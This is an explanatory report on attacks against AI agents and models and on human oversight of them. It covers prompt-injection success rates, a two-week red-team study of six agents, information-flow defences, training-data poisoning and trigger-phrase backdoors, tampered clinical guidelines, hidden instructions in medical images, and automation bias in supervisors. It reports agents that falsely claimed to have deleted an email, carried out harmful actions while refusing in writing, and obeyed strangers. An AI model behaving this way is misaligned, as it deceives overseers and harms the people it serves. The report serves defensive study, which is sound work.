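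OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes separate figures for direct and hidden attacks. In August 2026, direct attacks written by an automated attacker succeeded against its model GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05% of the time. Hidden attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol and slightly less often against two related models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out that these are rates within OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a real breach. In October, OpenAI reported results for GPT-6 Sol that put the success rate at 0.01% for direct attacks and 2.87% for hidden ones (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*).

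OpenAI and Anthropic both released newer models in November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes its models, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the card for Anthropic's. The June to October figures are therefore already a little old, and they are hard to compare across companies because each company chooses its own attacks and scenarios.

An attack success rate of about 3% can be tolerable or alarming. Suppose an office receives 200 letters a day and one in a thousand contains an attack. At 3%, the office should expect one or two successful hijackings in a working year. If one determined person sends 25 hostile letters, each with an independent 3% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is about 53%.

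### Two weeks with six agents

Competition scenarios are short, with one task, one planted text and one check. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when agents run for days among many people. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break six agents. Each agent had its own virtual machine, long-term memory, an email account and access to a shared chat, and was supposed to serve its owner's interests. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model with published weights, and two on Claude Opus 4.6.

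The paper describes eleven cases in which something went wrong. In many of them, the agents carried out requests from people who had no authority over them, with no hidden text involved. One agent gave a stranger a list of 124 emails and then the contents of nine that had nothing to do with that person. Another declined to reveal a Social Security number but forwarded the whole email containing it, along with bank and medical details. Ten emails with large attachments stopped an email server from working. At a stranger's request, two agents exchanged messages for at least nine days at their owners' expense.

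Some agents also reported success when they had failed. When a stranger pressed one agent to delete a confidential email, it disabled its own email program and said the secret was gone. The owner then found the message still in the mailbox. False reports like this weaken any scheme that relies on reviewing an agent's work afterwards, unless the reviewer checks the systems directly.

In one case, a stranger gained lasting influence over an agent through a document that the stranger could edit and the agent consulted for its rules. The agent removed people from the chat server on the stranger's behalf and, without being asked, passed the document to a second agent.

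Shapira and colleagues describe five cases in which the attacks failed. In one, an agent refused to spread hostile instructions to other agents. In another, an agent would not alter stored emails even though it had the technical access. Two agents discussed a researcher's requests and agreed on a more cautious policy. But failed attempts are weak evidence of safety, because several researchers failed to impersonate an owner before one succeeded.

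The study shows that such failures can happen, but it does not estimate how often. The agents had unrestricted access to their machines, contrary to the five-country guidance on agents, and the software was so immature that scheduled jobs often failed to run. A hospital could avoid several of these cases with ordinary access controls. The agents' poor grasp of who was entitled to what would be harder to fix, since they tended to satisfy whoever was most insistent.

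### Training and filters

Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in outside data. This clearly helps, as the gap between 0.5% and 8.5% in the competition suggests, and an organisation gets the benefit by choosing a more resistant model. The developer pays for the training, but the organisation has to retest each new version and may have to give up a model it prefers for other reasons. Greater general ability is no substitute for this training, because Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak and statistically insignificant relationship between a model's score on a difficult science test and its resistance to attack.

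Training models specifically to resist injection has not been enough either. Participants in the competition beat SecAlign-70B, a Meta model trained to separate instructions from data, more often than they beat the Claude and GPT models. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which attackers completely defeated a combination of two training methods and bypassed twelve other defences almost as easily. Designers of some of these defences had originally reported attack success rates of zero because they had tested them against attacks that did not adapt.

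Filters check a model's inputs and outputs and block whatever looks hostile. In the Opus 4.6 tests, added safeguards reduced attackers' success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. This helps against casual attackers, but a persistent one still has better than even odds. Filters also add delay and expense, and a strict one will block some harmless letters. A benefits office would then need staff to review the blocked letters, or claimants would have to wait.

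### Enforcing rules outside the model

Other designs assume that some attacks will fool the model, so they use ordinary software to limit the consequences. The most developed of these, information-flow control, attaches labels to data and checks them before every action.

Suppose a doctor asks an agent to deal with a referral letter from an outside clinic. One label shows whether a piece of data comes from a trusted source. The doctor's request does and the letter does not. A second label lists who may read the data. The patient's record might be open to the doctor, the ward nurse and the family physician, and a laboratory report to the doctor, the laboratory and the family physician. If the agent writes a summary based on both, only people who may read both sources may read the summary:

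R(summary) = R(record) ∩ R(report) = {doctor, family physician}

Trust follows a similar rule, so anything based partly on untrusted data counts as untrusted.

Software then checks each action against a policy. The agent may change a dose only if the decision rests entirely on trusted data. It may send information if the decision to send was trusted, or if every recipient is on the list of permitted readers. Suppose the letter contains a planted instruction to send the record to a stranger. The model may be fooled into requesting this. Because it has read untrusted text and the stranger is not on the list, the software blocks the request or refers it to a person, however the letter is worded. This policy is close to the rule David C endorsed, that a model's privileges should drop to those of the text's author.

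The software will also block legitimate work. Once the model has read the letter, the software treats every later decision as untrusted, including a dose change that the doctor wanted. An earlier design called FIDES reduces this problem by keeping the letter in a sealed container. The model that plans the work can file the letter or pass it on without reading it, and a separate, isolated model can extract a particular fact, such as a date. The planning model can open the container, but it then needs approval to act.

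### Security, completed tasks and human approvals

Kolluri and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, built a system called PRUDENTIA on top of FIDES. It gives the planning model the security rules in advance, so the model can look for a way to finish a task without breaking them. It also lets the agent ask a person to vouch for a document once, so a harmless email that lists ten jobs can need one approval instead of ten.

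The researchers compared four designs on AgentDojo, including an ordinary agent that needs approval for every action with consequences. They counted approvals only on tasks that the agent completed. The table gives their averages over five runs with OpenAI's o3-mini model. The approval count for PRUDENTIA is calculated from the reported 2.9-fold reduction.

| Design | Approvals needed, all completed tasks | Tasks completed with no approval |
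|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, approval for every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Basic information-flow control | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | about 17 | 59.1% |

The right-hand column matters most for a system with little supervision. Without anyone to approve its actions, PRUDENTIA would complete about three tasks in five, and the ordinary agent about one in four. With a newer model, o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed 19.2 approvals, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% versus 75.7%).

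The finding that no attack succeeded in the AgentDojo comparison follows from the rules and from an assumption that a person asked to approve a malicious action would refuse. The researchers did not measure it. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that people who get frequent requests start approving them without much thought. Fewer requests may therefore lead people to consider each one more carefully, though the study did not test that.

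WASP tests attacks on agents that use imitation versions of the websites GitLab and Reddit. Hidden instructions diverted the ordinary agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and the site. PRUDENTIA blocked every attack without needing any approvals, and it completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent with all four models. On Reddit with o3-mini, it completed 58.3% of tasks, compared with 25.0% for the ordinary agent, because the planted text did not distract it.

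WASP is an unusually favourable case, however, because the agent can do its two legitimate tasks, posting a comment and voting for a post, without reading what strangers have written. A caseworker's agent has to read a claim to decide what to do about it. On such tasks, the agent must either ask for approval or leave the work unfinished.

Information-flow control also requires someone to label the data correctly and write a policy for every tool, which would be a large job in a hospital with decades of records. Earlier designs completed up to 30% fewer tasks than undefended agents when nobody could approve exceptions, and they used more computing. The guarantee covers only attacks through untrusted data. It assumes that the user and the tools are trustworthy, so it doesn't protect against a malicious employee or a corrupted tool, and it doesn't prevent the model from misreading a lab value.

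### From simulated offices to hospitals, ministries and commands

The competition gave attackers advantages they would rarely have in practice. They saw the conversation leading up to the attack and knew which action to trigger. Someone attacking a hospital would first have to find out what its agent can do and how it identifies patients. For this reason, Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on what an attack can achieve in a single turn, not as a forecast of real attacks.

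The bound applies to the conditions tested, and other conditions could be worse. Attackers could not adapt to the agent's responses within a conversation or continue over several days. The rates are also averages across all participants, including beginners, although a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. A foreign intelligence service would resemble those few, but with more time and money. Because government platforms such as the Pentagon's GenAI.mil use commercial models, an attacker could privately refine a text on the public version, or on a similar model, and send it to the real target only once.

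Institutions may differ more in where their agents' text comes from than in which model they use. A ministry that takes letters from the public, or a hospital that takes referrals from hundreds of clinics, resembles the simulated office fairly closely. Strangers cannot write to a classified military network, but an agent that helps intelligence analysts there would still read hostile text as part of its normal work, because analysts study intercepted messages and captured documents that an adversary wrote.

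Simulations also leave out the people and systems that might catch a hijacked agent's actions. For example, a bank may stop an unusual payment, or a pharmacist may query an unusual prescription. These checks reduce the harm from a successful hijacking, but the attack success rate does not reflect them. The simulated rate is closer to the real risk where an institution has removed such checks to save time.

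Organisations can narrow these gaps by testing their own agents, with their own forms and permissions. Dziemian and colleagues have made this easier by releasing their test environment, though without most of the attack texts. Gray Swan has also begun to test agents outside simulated workplaces. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a three-week contest with large prizes for hijacking production agents, in which participants face both the model and the software around it.

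## Experiments with poisoned data and manipulated inputs

The hijacking tests in simulated offices gave hostile instructions to models that had not been tampered with. An attacker can also corrupt the data a model learns from or consults (data poisoning), or alter an image, signal or text so that the model misreads it. Neither attack requires the agent to exceed its permissions. A prescribing agent that has learned a false dose can do what a doctor asked and still harm the patient. Information-flow control would not necessarily prevent this, because it checks the source of data, not their accuracy.

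### Medical misinformation in training data

Language models learn much of what they know about medicine from the open internet, where anyone can publish. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a public collection of training text. They replaced a small part of it with medical misinformation and compared models trained on the altered text with models trained on clean data.

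In one paper, replacing 0.001% of the training tokens (words and word fragments) made models more likely to spread medical errors. For vaccines, the researchers replaced one million of 100 billion tokens with 2,000 false articles, which cost five dollars to generate, and harmful content rose by 4.8%, according to the paper's figures quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. A clinic would struggle to notice such a small rise from its own cases.

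The poisoned models scored as well as the clean ones on the public benchmarks that developers routinely use to evaluate medical models. NYU Langone, the New York hospital system where the team works, called this unexpected. A likely explanation is that these benchmarks consist mainly of exam questions from across medicine, so a model that has learned false claims about a few topics can still answer nearly all of them correctly. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model's training data were clean.

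Alber and colleagues propose checking the model's answers instead. Their check uses a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships, such as which drugs treat a disease. Software compares the claims in each answer with the graph and flags those that do not match. In a simulation, this caught 91.9% of the harmful content. The researchers also report an F1 score of 85.7%, which combines the share of harmful content caught (*R*) with the share of flagged content that really was harmful (*P*):

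F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

With *R* at 0.919, *P* is about 0.80, so roughly one flag in five was a false alarm. That share would be higher in a service where harmful answers were rarer than in the simulation. The check is also better suited to false statements than to omissions, such as a missing warning about a side effect.

### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

Alber and colleagues measured the poison as a share of the training data. Larger models look safer on that measure because they are trained on more data, so an attacker would need more poisoned text to reach the same share. In a collection of ten trillion tokens, 0.001% is 100 million tokens, or about 200,000 articles of the length they used.

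In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities challenged this reasoning in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025). They trained 72 models in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and gave the larger models proportionately more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text and ran each setup three times.

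A hundred poisoned documents had no clear effect, but 250 were enough for the attack to work at every model size tested, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If this pattern holds for even bigger models, poisoning gets easier as training collections grow, because the attacker has more places to plant the same number of documents.

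The researchers implanted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger phrase. The poisoned models wrote gibberish after the phrase and normal text otherwise. The researchers measured the effect using perplexity, a score that rises as text becomes less predictable. A rise of 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded, and the poisoned models' scores rose by more than 200.

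The result has limited implications for a hospital or a military command because the implanted behaviour was gibberish. Staff would notice gibberish at once and stop using the system, but a wrong dose that looked reasonable could go unnoticed for months. Gibberish may also be easier to implant than misinformation. An attacker can link it to a trigger that hardly appears elsewhere, so no clean document contradicts the link, whereas a great many true statements contradict a false claim about a vaccine. The near-constant number of poisoned documents may therefore not apply to the misinformation that Alber and colleagues planted.

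Souly and colleagues found the same pattern for two other behaviours: switching from English to German after a trigger, and complying with harmful requests, which they implanted during fine-tuning, the later training in following instructions. Even when they raised the number of clean fine-tuning examples from 1,000 to 100,000, success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

Further training on clean text gradually weakened the German backdoor. The researchers did not test whether backdoors from early training survive the safety training that commercial models receive, or whether an attacker could implant more complex behavior, such as an agent taking a harmful action only in a certain context. Their largest model was small by commercial standards. The results are strong evidence that developers should measure poisoning by the number of poisoned documents rather than their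 percentage of the training data, but the researchers did not demonstrate a complete attack on a model in use.

### Tampered guidelines and false memories

An attacker can also poison the sources a trained model retrieves, such as the libraries of clinical guidelines that hospitals connect to models to keep answers current.

In *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues (2026) wrote 500 hospital cases and showed 21 models two versions of a guideline for each case, one genuine and one with a single harmful change. When asked to choose the more trustworthy version, the models chose the altered one in 40.6% of 10,500 decisions, only somewhat less often than the 50% expected from guessing.

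The models did worst on changes that could directly hurt a patient. They chose a version with a missing drug warning 61.7% of the time, but one marked as outdated only 11.9% of the time. They also tended to pick whichever version came first. Their accuracy was 82.3% when the genuine guideline came first and 36.7% when the altered one did. In about two-thirds of the wrong choices, the model's stated reason was that the two versions were equivalent.

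Models that reason at length before answering averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 57.4% for the others. But *Emerging Cyber Attack Risks of Medical AI Agents*, an earlier study from 2025 of agents with web and email tools, found that reasoning models were often more susceptible to attack. False information misled an agent running on the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 up to 90% of the time. The two tests used different models and tasks, so a health service cannot assume that a reasoning model will be safer.

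Omar and colleagues gave the models no tools for looking up the original guideline, which made the task harder than it might be in practice. The task was also easier in one respect, because an agent that retrieves only a tampered guideline has no genuine version to compare it with. A hospital can also use ordinary software, rather than the model's judgement, to check that a file is identical to the one its publisher issued, however convincing the altered text may be.

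An agent's memory is harder to verify because no publisher holds an official copy. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) tested whether someone could plant false memories in a patient-records agent only by sending it queries. This was much harder when the memory already held correct entries about the patient. With OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, the attack succeeded 6% of the time when the agent retrieved three relevant memories per query and 38% when it retrieved ten.

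The memory in that test began with only six entries. The researchers expect poisoning to be harder in a hospital with millions of records, where many hostile queries might also be noticed. The large number of records would protect new patients least, because the agent has few or no correct memories about them.

### Hidden instructions in medical images

Some models interpret images as well as text, so an attacker can hide an instruction in a scan. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) tested this on images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers. The images included liver scans, photographs of melanomas, and pictures from endoscopes and microscopes. The researchers added instructions to ignore the cancer, some too small or faint for a person to notice easily, and asked four models to describe the images.

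| Model | Cancers missed without an attack | Cancers missed with an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The attacks made the models miss two to four times as many cancers. Even without an attack, the models missed too many obvious cancers to work unsupervised. Faint text was about as harmful as bold text for GPT-4o and Reka Core, but much less harmful than bold text for the two Claude models.

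The researchers also tried having a second copy of the model look for malicious content and correct the first. This failed to protect Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core. An instruction to behave ethically reduced the success rate of attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8%. Organisations that plan to replace a human supervisor with another model may face the same problem as the second copy, because an image that fools one model may also fool the other.

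Adding more models has the same weakness if they all read the same tampered record. *The Model Knows Better* (2026) tests a different defence, in which a checker compares each interpretation in a patient's record with the recorded observations and with medical knowledge. If a planted note played down the risk to a newborn, the checker could reject it because the record also showed a detectable viral load. This defence depends on the attacker not altering the observations.

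Every patient in Clusmann and colleagues' study had cancer, so the study could not show whether an attacker can make a model report a tumour that is not there. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a 2026 review, classed the study as not mimicking real-world conditions because of "intentional misrepresentation". Attackers misrepresent things intentionally, so this is a weak objection to a security test. A better objection is that the study assumed the attacker could alter the image.

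In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) tested four models on eight tasks, including detecting bleeding, using 100 clips of surgical video. False text that stayed on screen throughout a clip reduced the accuracy of the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 80% to 50%, and that of OpenAI's o4-mini-high from 65% to 24%. Text that appeared only briefly reduced accuracy less. Developers have since replaced all four models, but newer ones have similar weaknesses.

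This study also tested for false alarms, using ten clips without bleeding. The accuracy of the Chinese model Qwen 2.5-VL fell from 70% to 3% when on-screen text falsely indicated bleeding. In an operating theatre, repeated false alarms could lead surgeons to ignore real warnings.

To carry out the surgical attack, someone would need control of the connection between the camera and the model. They could then also freeze the picture or cut it off, which would endanger the patient even if the hospital used no AI. Imported scans are a more worrying route. Clusmann and colleagues point out that hospitals routinely receive images from outside radiologists on discs or through servers with varying protection, so an attacker might not have to break into the hospital.

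### Medical advice and agents in patient records

A study of medical advice produced some of the highest attack success rates. Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, ran 216 simulated conversations between patients and three small commercial models. In half of them, a program added hidden instructions to the patient's message. The models recommended an unsafe treatment in 102 of these 108 conversations (94.4%), compared with 4 of the 108 without an attack. In 75 of the attacked conversations, the model still gave the bad advice at a follow-up.

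Two of the models recommended thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient every time. The third, Claude 3 Haiku, refused. In October 2025 the researchers tried a refined attack with the same drug on three leading models. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended it in all five runs, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in four of five. Five runs are too few to estimate these rates precisely. A model that recommended the drug 55% of the time would do so in all five runs about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

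These rates are far above the 0.5% to 8.5% recorded in the later Gray Swan competition, probably largely because of where the attackers put their text. In the competition they hid it in outside data, which developers train models to distrust, while Lee and colleagues changed the patient's own message, which a model is supposed to follow. Their attack also only had to change what the model wrote, whereas attacks in the competition had to trigger a harmful action and conceal it. To change a patient's message in practice, an attacker would need something like a malicious browser extension on the patient's device.

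Careful design can block some of these attacks. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026) tested attacks on a healthcare workflow before and after a redesign. After the redesign, data fields from the user's device never enter the instructions the server writes for the model, so attacks through those fields no longer apply. This alone cannot protect a chatbot for patients, because the patient's message has to reach the model.

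*MPIB* (2026), a benchmark for medical prompt injection, measures the rate of severe clinical harm separately from the attack success rate, because an attack can change a model's answer without injuring anyone. Across 13 models, the two rates did not always rise and fall together. A larger share of failures were moderately severe when attacks came through retrieved documents than when they came through the conversation. A health service that compared models only by attack success rate could choose one that attackers fool less often but that causes more severe harm.

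Agents that can write to patient records pose a more direct danger. For *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) built more than 50 simulated services, including one for medical records, and a program that searches for successful attacks. When told to prescribe a drug the patient was allergic to, agents complied about 47% of the time on average. Many hospitals' prescribing software already checks orders against recorded allergies, but this would protect patients only if the agent's orders went through the same check and the agent could not override the alert.

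Chen and colleagues also found that some agents carried out a harmful action and then refused the request in writing. These refusals would mislead a supervisor who read only the agents' replies, as would the false reports of success in the two-week study of six agents.

An agent can also violate confidentiality without revealing anything in its reply. *Accessed, never disclosed* (2026) tests whether medical agents open names, Social Security numbers and other identifying details for tasks that do not require them, such as adjusting a diabetes medication. It compares a general instruction to avoid such data with a formal access policy that marks the tool for retrieving it as restricted. Neither is a firm limit, because the model still decides whether to open the data.

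### Camouflage and military sensors

Armed forces use AI models to find vehicles, people and buildings in drone and satellite images. Researchers have shown that carefully calculated patterns can make such models misread an image, and that some patterns work when printed on real objects. Zuxuan Wu, Tom Goldstein and colleagues, for example, made a sweater with a pattern that stopped detection software from registering the person wearing it. The sweater worked in controlled settings but was generally ineffective against real surveillance.

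Military conditions are even harder for the attacker. A pattern on a vehicle has to work from an unknown height and angle, in changing light and under mud. A printed pattern may also have no effect on a sensor that detects heat or radar reflections.

In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study from the US research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) asked whether an enemy could use adversarial attacks to hide objects from the Defense Department's AI systems. They found many of the attacks infeasible in operations, because attackers would have to know too much about the system and would lack a practical way to deliver the attack. They also pointed to proven methods of concealment that do not depend on how the model works. Netting and smoke, for example, can hide a vehicle from both people and software.

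*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) argues that attacks developed in academic research often ignore operating conditions and may fail in the real world. Attackers who already have access to a network can often do more through ordinary hacking. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study for the US Air Force, calls strong cyber defence the first line of protection against "many (probably most)" attacks on AI. It also recommends that testers attack the AI component directly, since conventional security tests may miss its particular weaknesses.

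The RAND finding is limited because it dates from 2022 and concerns hidden objects. A decoy that makes software see a target where there is none could be more dangerous if the software controls a weapon. An enemy that captured a drone might also recover its model and learn much of what RAND considered hard to know. In their medical experiments, Clusmann and colleagues needed no access to a model's weights, so a military that uses general-purpose models to interpret images cannot rely on keeping the weights secret for protection.

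In 2019 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception), a programme that developed defences against deceptive inputs and released tools for testing them. A later programme, SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), aims to build a red team that can attack AI-enabled battlefield systems under realistic conditions. SABER is closer to the question RAND raised, but its most informative results may remain secret because an enemy could learn from them which attacks work.

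Medical researchers have published attack success rates for named models, with the number of trials, so a hospital can repeat a test on its own system. Few comparable figures are public for military detectors, and the best-known feasibility study is four years old. However, RAND examined whether an attacker could reach the system at all, which most of the medical studies assume. A similar study of how easily outsiders could insert an altered scan or guideline into a hospital would help researchers use the medical success rates to estimate risk.

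### Jamming and the loss of the operator

The operator of a remotely controlled drone can supervise it only while the communications link works. The drone sends video by radio and the operator sends commands back. An enemy can cut off this supervision without attacking the AI model by using a jammer, which transmits noise on the same frequencies. If the noise is strong enough, the receiver can no longer pick out the signal.

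Designers have to decide in advance what the drone should do when it loses contact with its operator. It can land, circle or fly home, but then the enemy has stopped the mission with a radio transmitter. Or software on the drone can continue without the operator. In a limited version, the operator selects a target before losing contact, and the software follows it for the last part of the flight. The operator can then no longer call off the attack if a civilian comes into view. In a more autonomous version, the software searches an area and selects targets without human involvement.

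Jamming can cut the radio link between a weapon and its operator, which gives militaries a reason to remove supervision even if they would prefer to keep it. It also makes manipulated inputs more dangerous. An operator may notice that a supposed tank is made of plywood, but if the link fails, the decoy has to fool only the software. Engineers who test the detector and the radio separately could miss this risk, since each might pass its own test.

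Designers have other options, however. Both sides in the war in Ukraine have used drones controlled through a long optical fibre that unwinds behind them. Radio jamming cannot affect the fibre, so the operator keeps control, though the cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break. Radios that change frequency rapidly are harder to jam, and commanders can restrict autonomous attacks to areas where they expect no civilians. Hospitals are under less pressure of this kind because, when a network fails, staff can often return to paper records and telephone calls, which tends to put people back in charge.

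## Experiments on whether human supervisors catch errors

Putting people back in charge protects patients only if those people notice when something is wrong. The calculation for an office that reads 200 documents a day was based on the assumption that a reviewer catches 80% of harmful actions. Researchers can measure such rates by giving people advice from a machine, making some of it wrong, and counting how often they accept the wrong advice.

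### Automation bias, justified trust, fatigue and lost skill

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available information shows it is wrong. It can cause errors of commission, such as giving a dose the software proposed even though the patient's chart rules it out, and errors of omission, such as missing a tumour because the software did not mark it.

Accepting a wrong output is sometimes reasonable. Suppose an operator working alone identifies aircraft correctly 75% of the time, and software does so 95% of the time. When the operator cannot see the aircraft well, trusting the software is justified, even though it will sometimes be wrong. Automation bias occurs when the operator can plainly see that the aircraft's tail does not match the software's answer but accepts the answer anyway. People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, when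 they reject advice that is more reliable than their own judgement.

Approval fatigue and skill loss can both look like automation bias to an observer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who click "approve" many times stop paying close attention to what they are approving. This can happen even to people who do not trust the machine. With skill loss, a reviewer pays attention but is too out of practice to recognise the error. Reducing the number of requests would help only with approval fatigue.

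### Friend or foe in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. A related judgement failed in 2003, when Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person completed ten rounds, each with 7 or 10 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, after giving a first answer, they received a recommendation from a supposed AI algorithm or human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

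Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that the middle group knew enough about AI to feel confident but too little to recognise its limits. A well-tested human analyst persuaded participants most often, but among advisers still in testing, the AI was more persuasive than the human.

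These figures count changes for the better and for the worse together. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing, so many had good reason to take advice. The study is better evidence of who relies on AI than of how often people ignore signs that it is wrong.

A follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), came closer to measuring automation bias. The researchers gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To measure bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to work out the answer. When the AI's advice was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison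 group, after adjustment for practice scores and other differences. The cadets also responded more to evidence of testing, changing their answers almost twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training may explain the difference, but they acknowledge they cannot prove it. West Point selects its students, and the public took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets.

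The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which would make excessive distrust the larger problem. This figure is probably too high. The cadets' 516 trials nearly equal the number of easier rounds in which they received any AI advice (236 × 5 × 0.44 ≈ 519), so the count seems to include rounds in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer, leaving nothing to change. The rates for following wrong advice may also be too low, because some participants had already made the same mistake.

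### Doctors given wrong advice

The 2025 trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual resources. The researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations for a randomly chosen half of the physicians. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

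Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received the flawed set, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. The first group's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. These averages cover all six cases, including three that were unaltered. If the errors did not affect performance on those three, the drop on the altered cases would be about 28 points.

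Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that every physician had taken the course, so the trial shows that training did not prevent the harm, but not whether training reduced it. The trial also had no group working without AI, so the physicians given flawed advice may have done worse partly because they lacked the help that correct advice gave the others. Another simulated study, of 223 health professionals, did have a baseline, and wrong advice pushed their accuracy significantly below it, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education.

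Sánchez also reviews an experiment with a much larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. In the office with 200 documents a day, a reviewer who caught only 20% of harmful actions would leave a 55% daily chance of harm, compared with 18% for one who caught 80%.

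People can also miss problems that an AI system fails to flag. In a small study, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service typically detected 71% of a set of cancers when working alone, but 39% when helped by an AI system that had missed those cancers. Designs in which an agent requests human help only when it is unsure could pose a similar risk, because a person may take the lack of a request as a sign that all is well.

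These experiments included far more errors than a system in routine use would normally make, and the participants knew that no patient would be harmed. Real consequences might make people more careful. However, Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Reviewers may therefore become worse at catching the remaining errors as systems improve.

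### Selective acceptance and better displays

In three other experiments, people did not follow an algorithm's prediction more than a human expert's. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran the experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, who received a prediction from one source or the other. In the second experiment, people were more likely to follow advice from either source when it matched a stereotype about an ethnic group, which the researchers call selective adherence.

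The third experiment tested civil servants and did not find selective adherence. It took place soon after a national scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think had made officials more alert to the problem. If selective adherence occurs in practice, a reviewer could have a good average catch rate and still protect particular groups poorly, because the reviewer would tend to question surprising errors and accept those that confirmed a prejudice.

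Sánchez cites a similar result from medicine, in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they believed it came from an AI system or a human expert. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to advice. It is just as dangerous, since one AI system can repeat the same mistake to thousands of people.

Better displays can help supervisors catch errors. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which were deliberately wrong. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a score and a traffic light based on the average rating from three models of different families. This half scored 7.6 percentage points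 higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be small. The display would also give little protection against an attack that fools all the models.

Another approach is to make people think before they see the machine's answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested designs that do this, for example by asking for the person's own decision first. Participants relied less on wrong advice with these designs than when the system simply explained its recommendation. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so an institution that chooses software by user satisfaction may reject the safer design.

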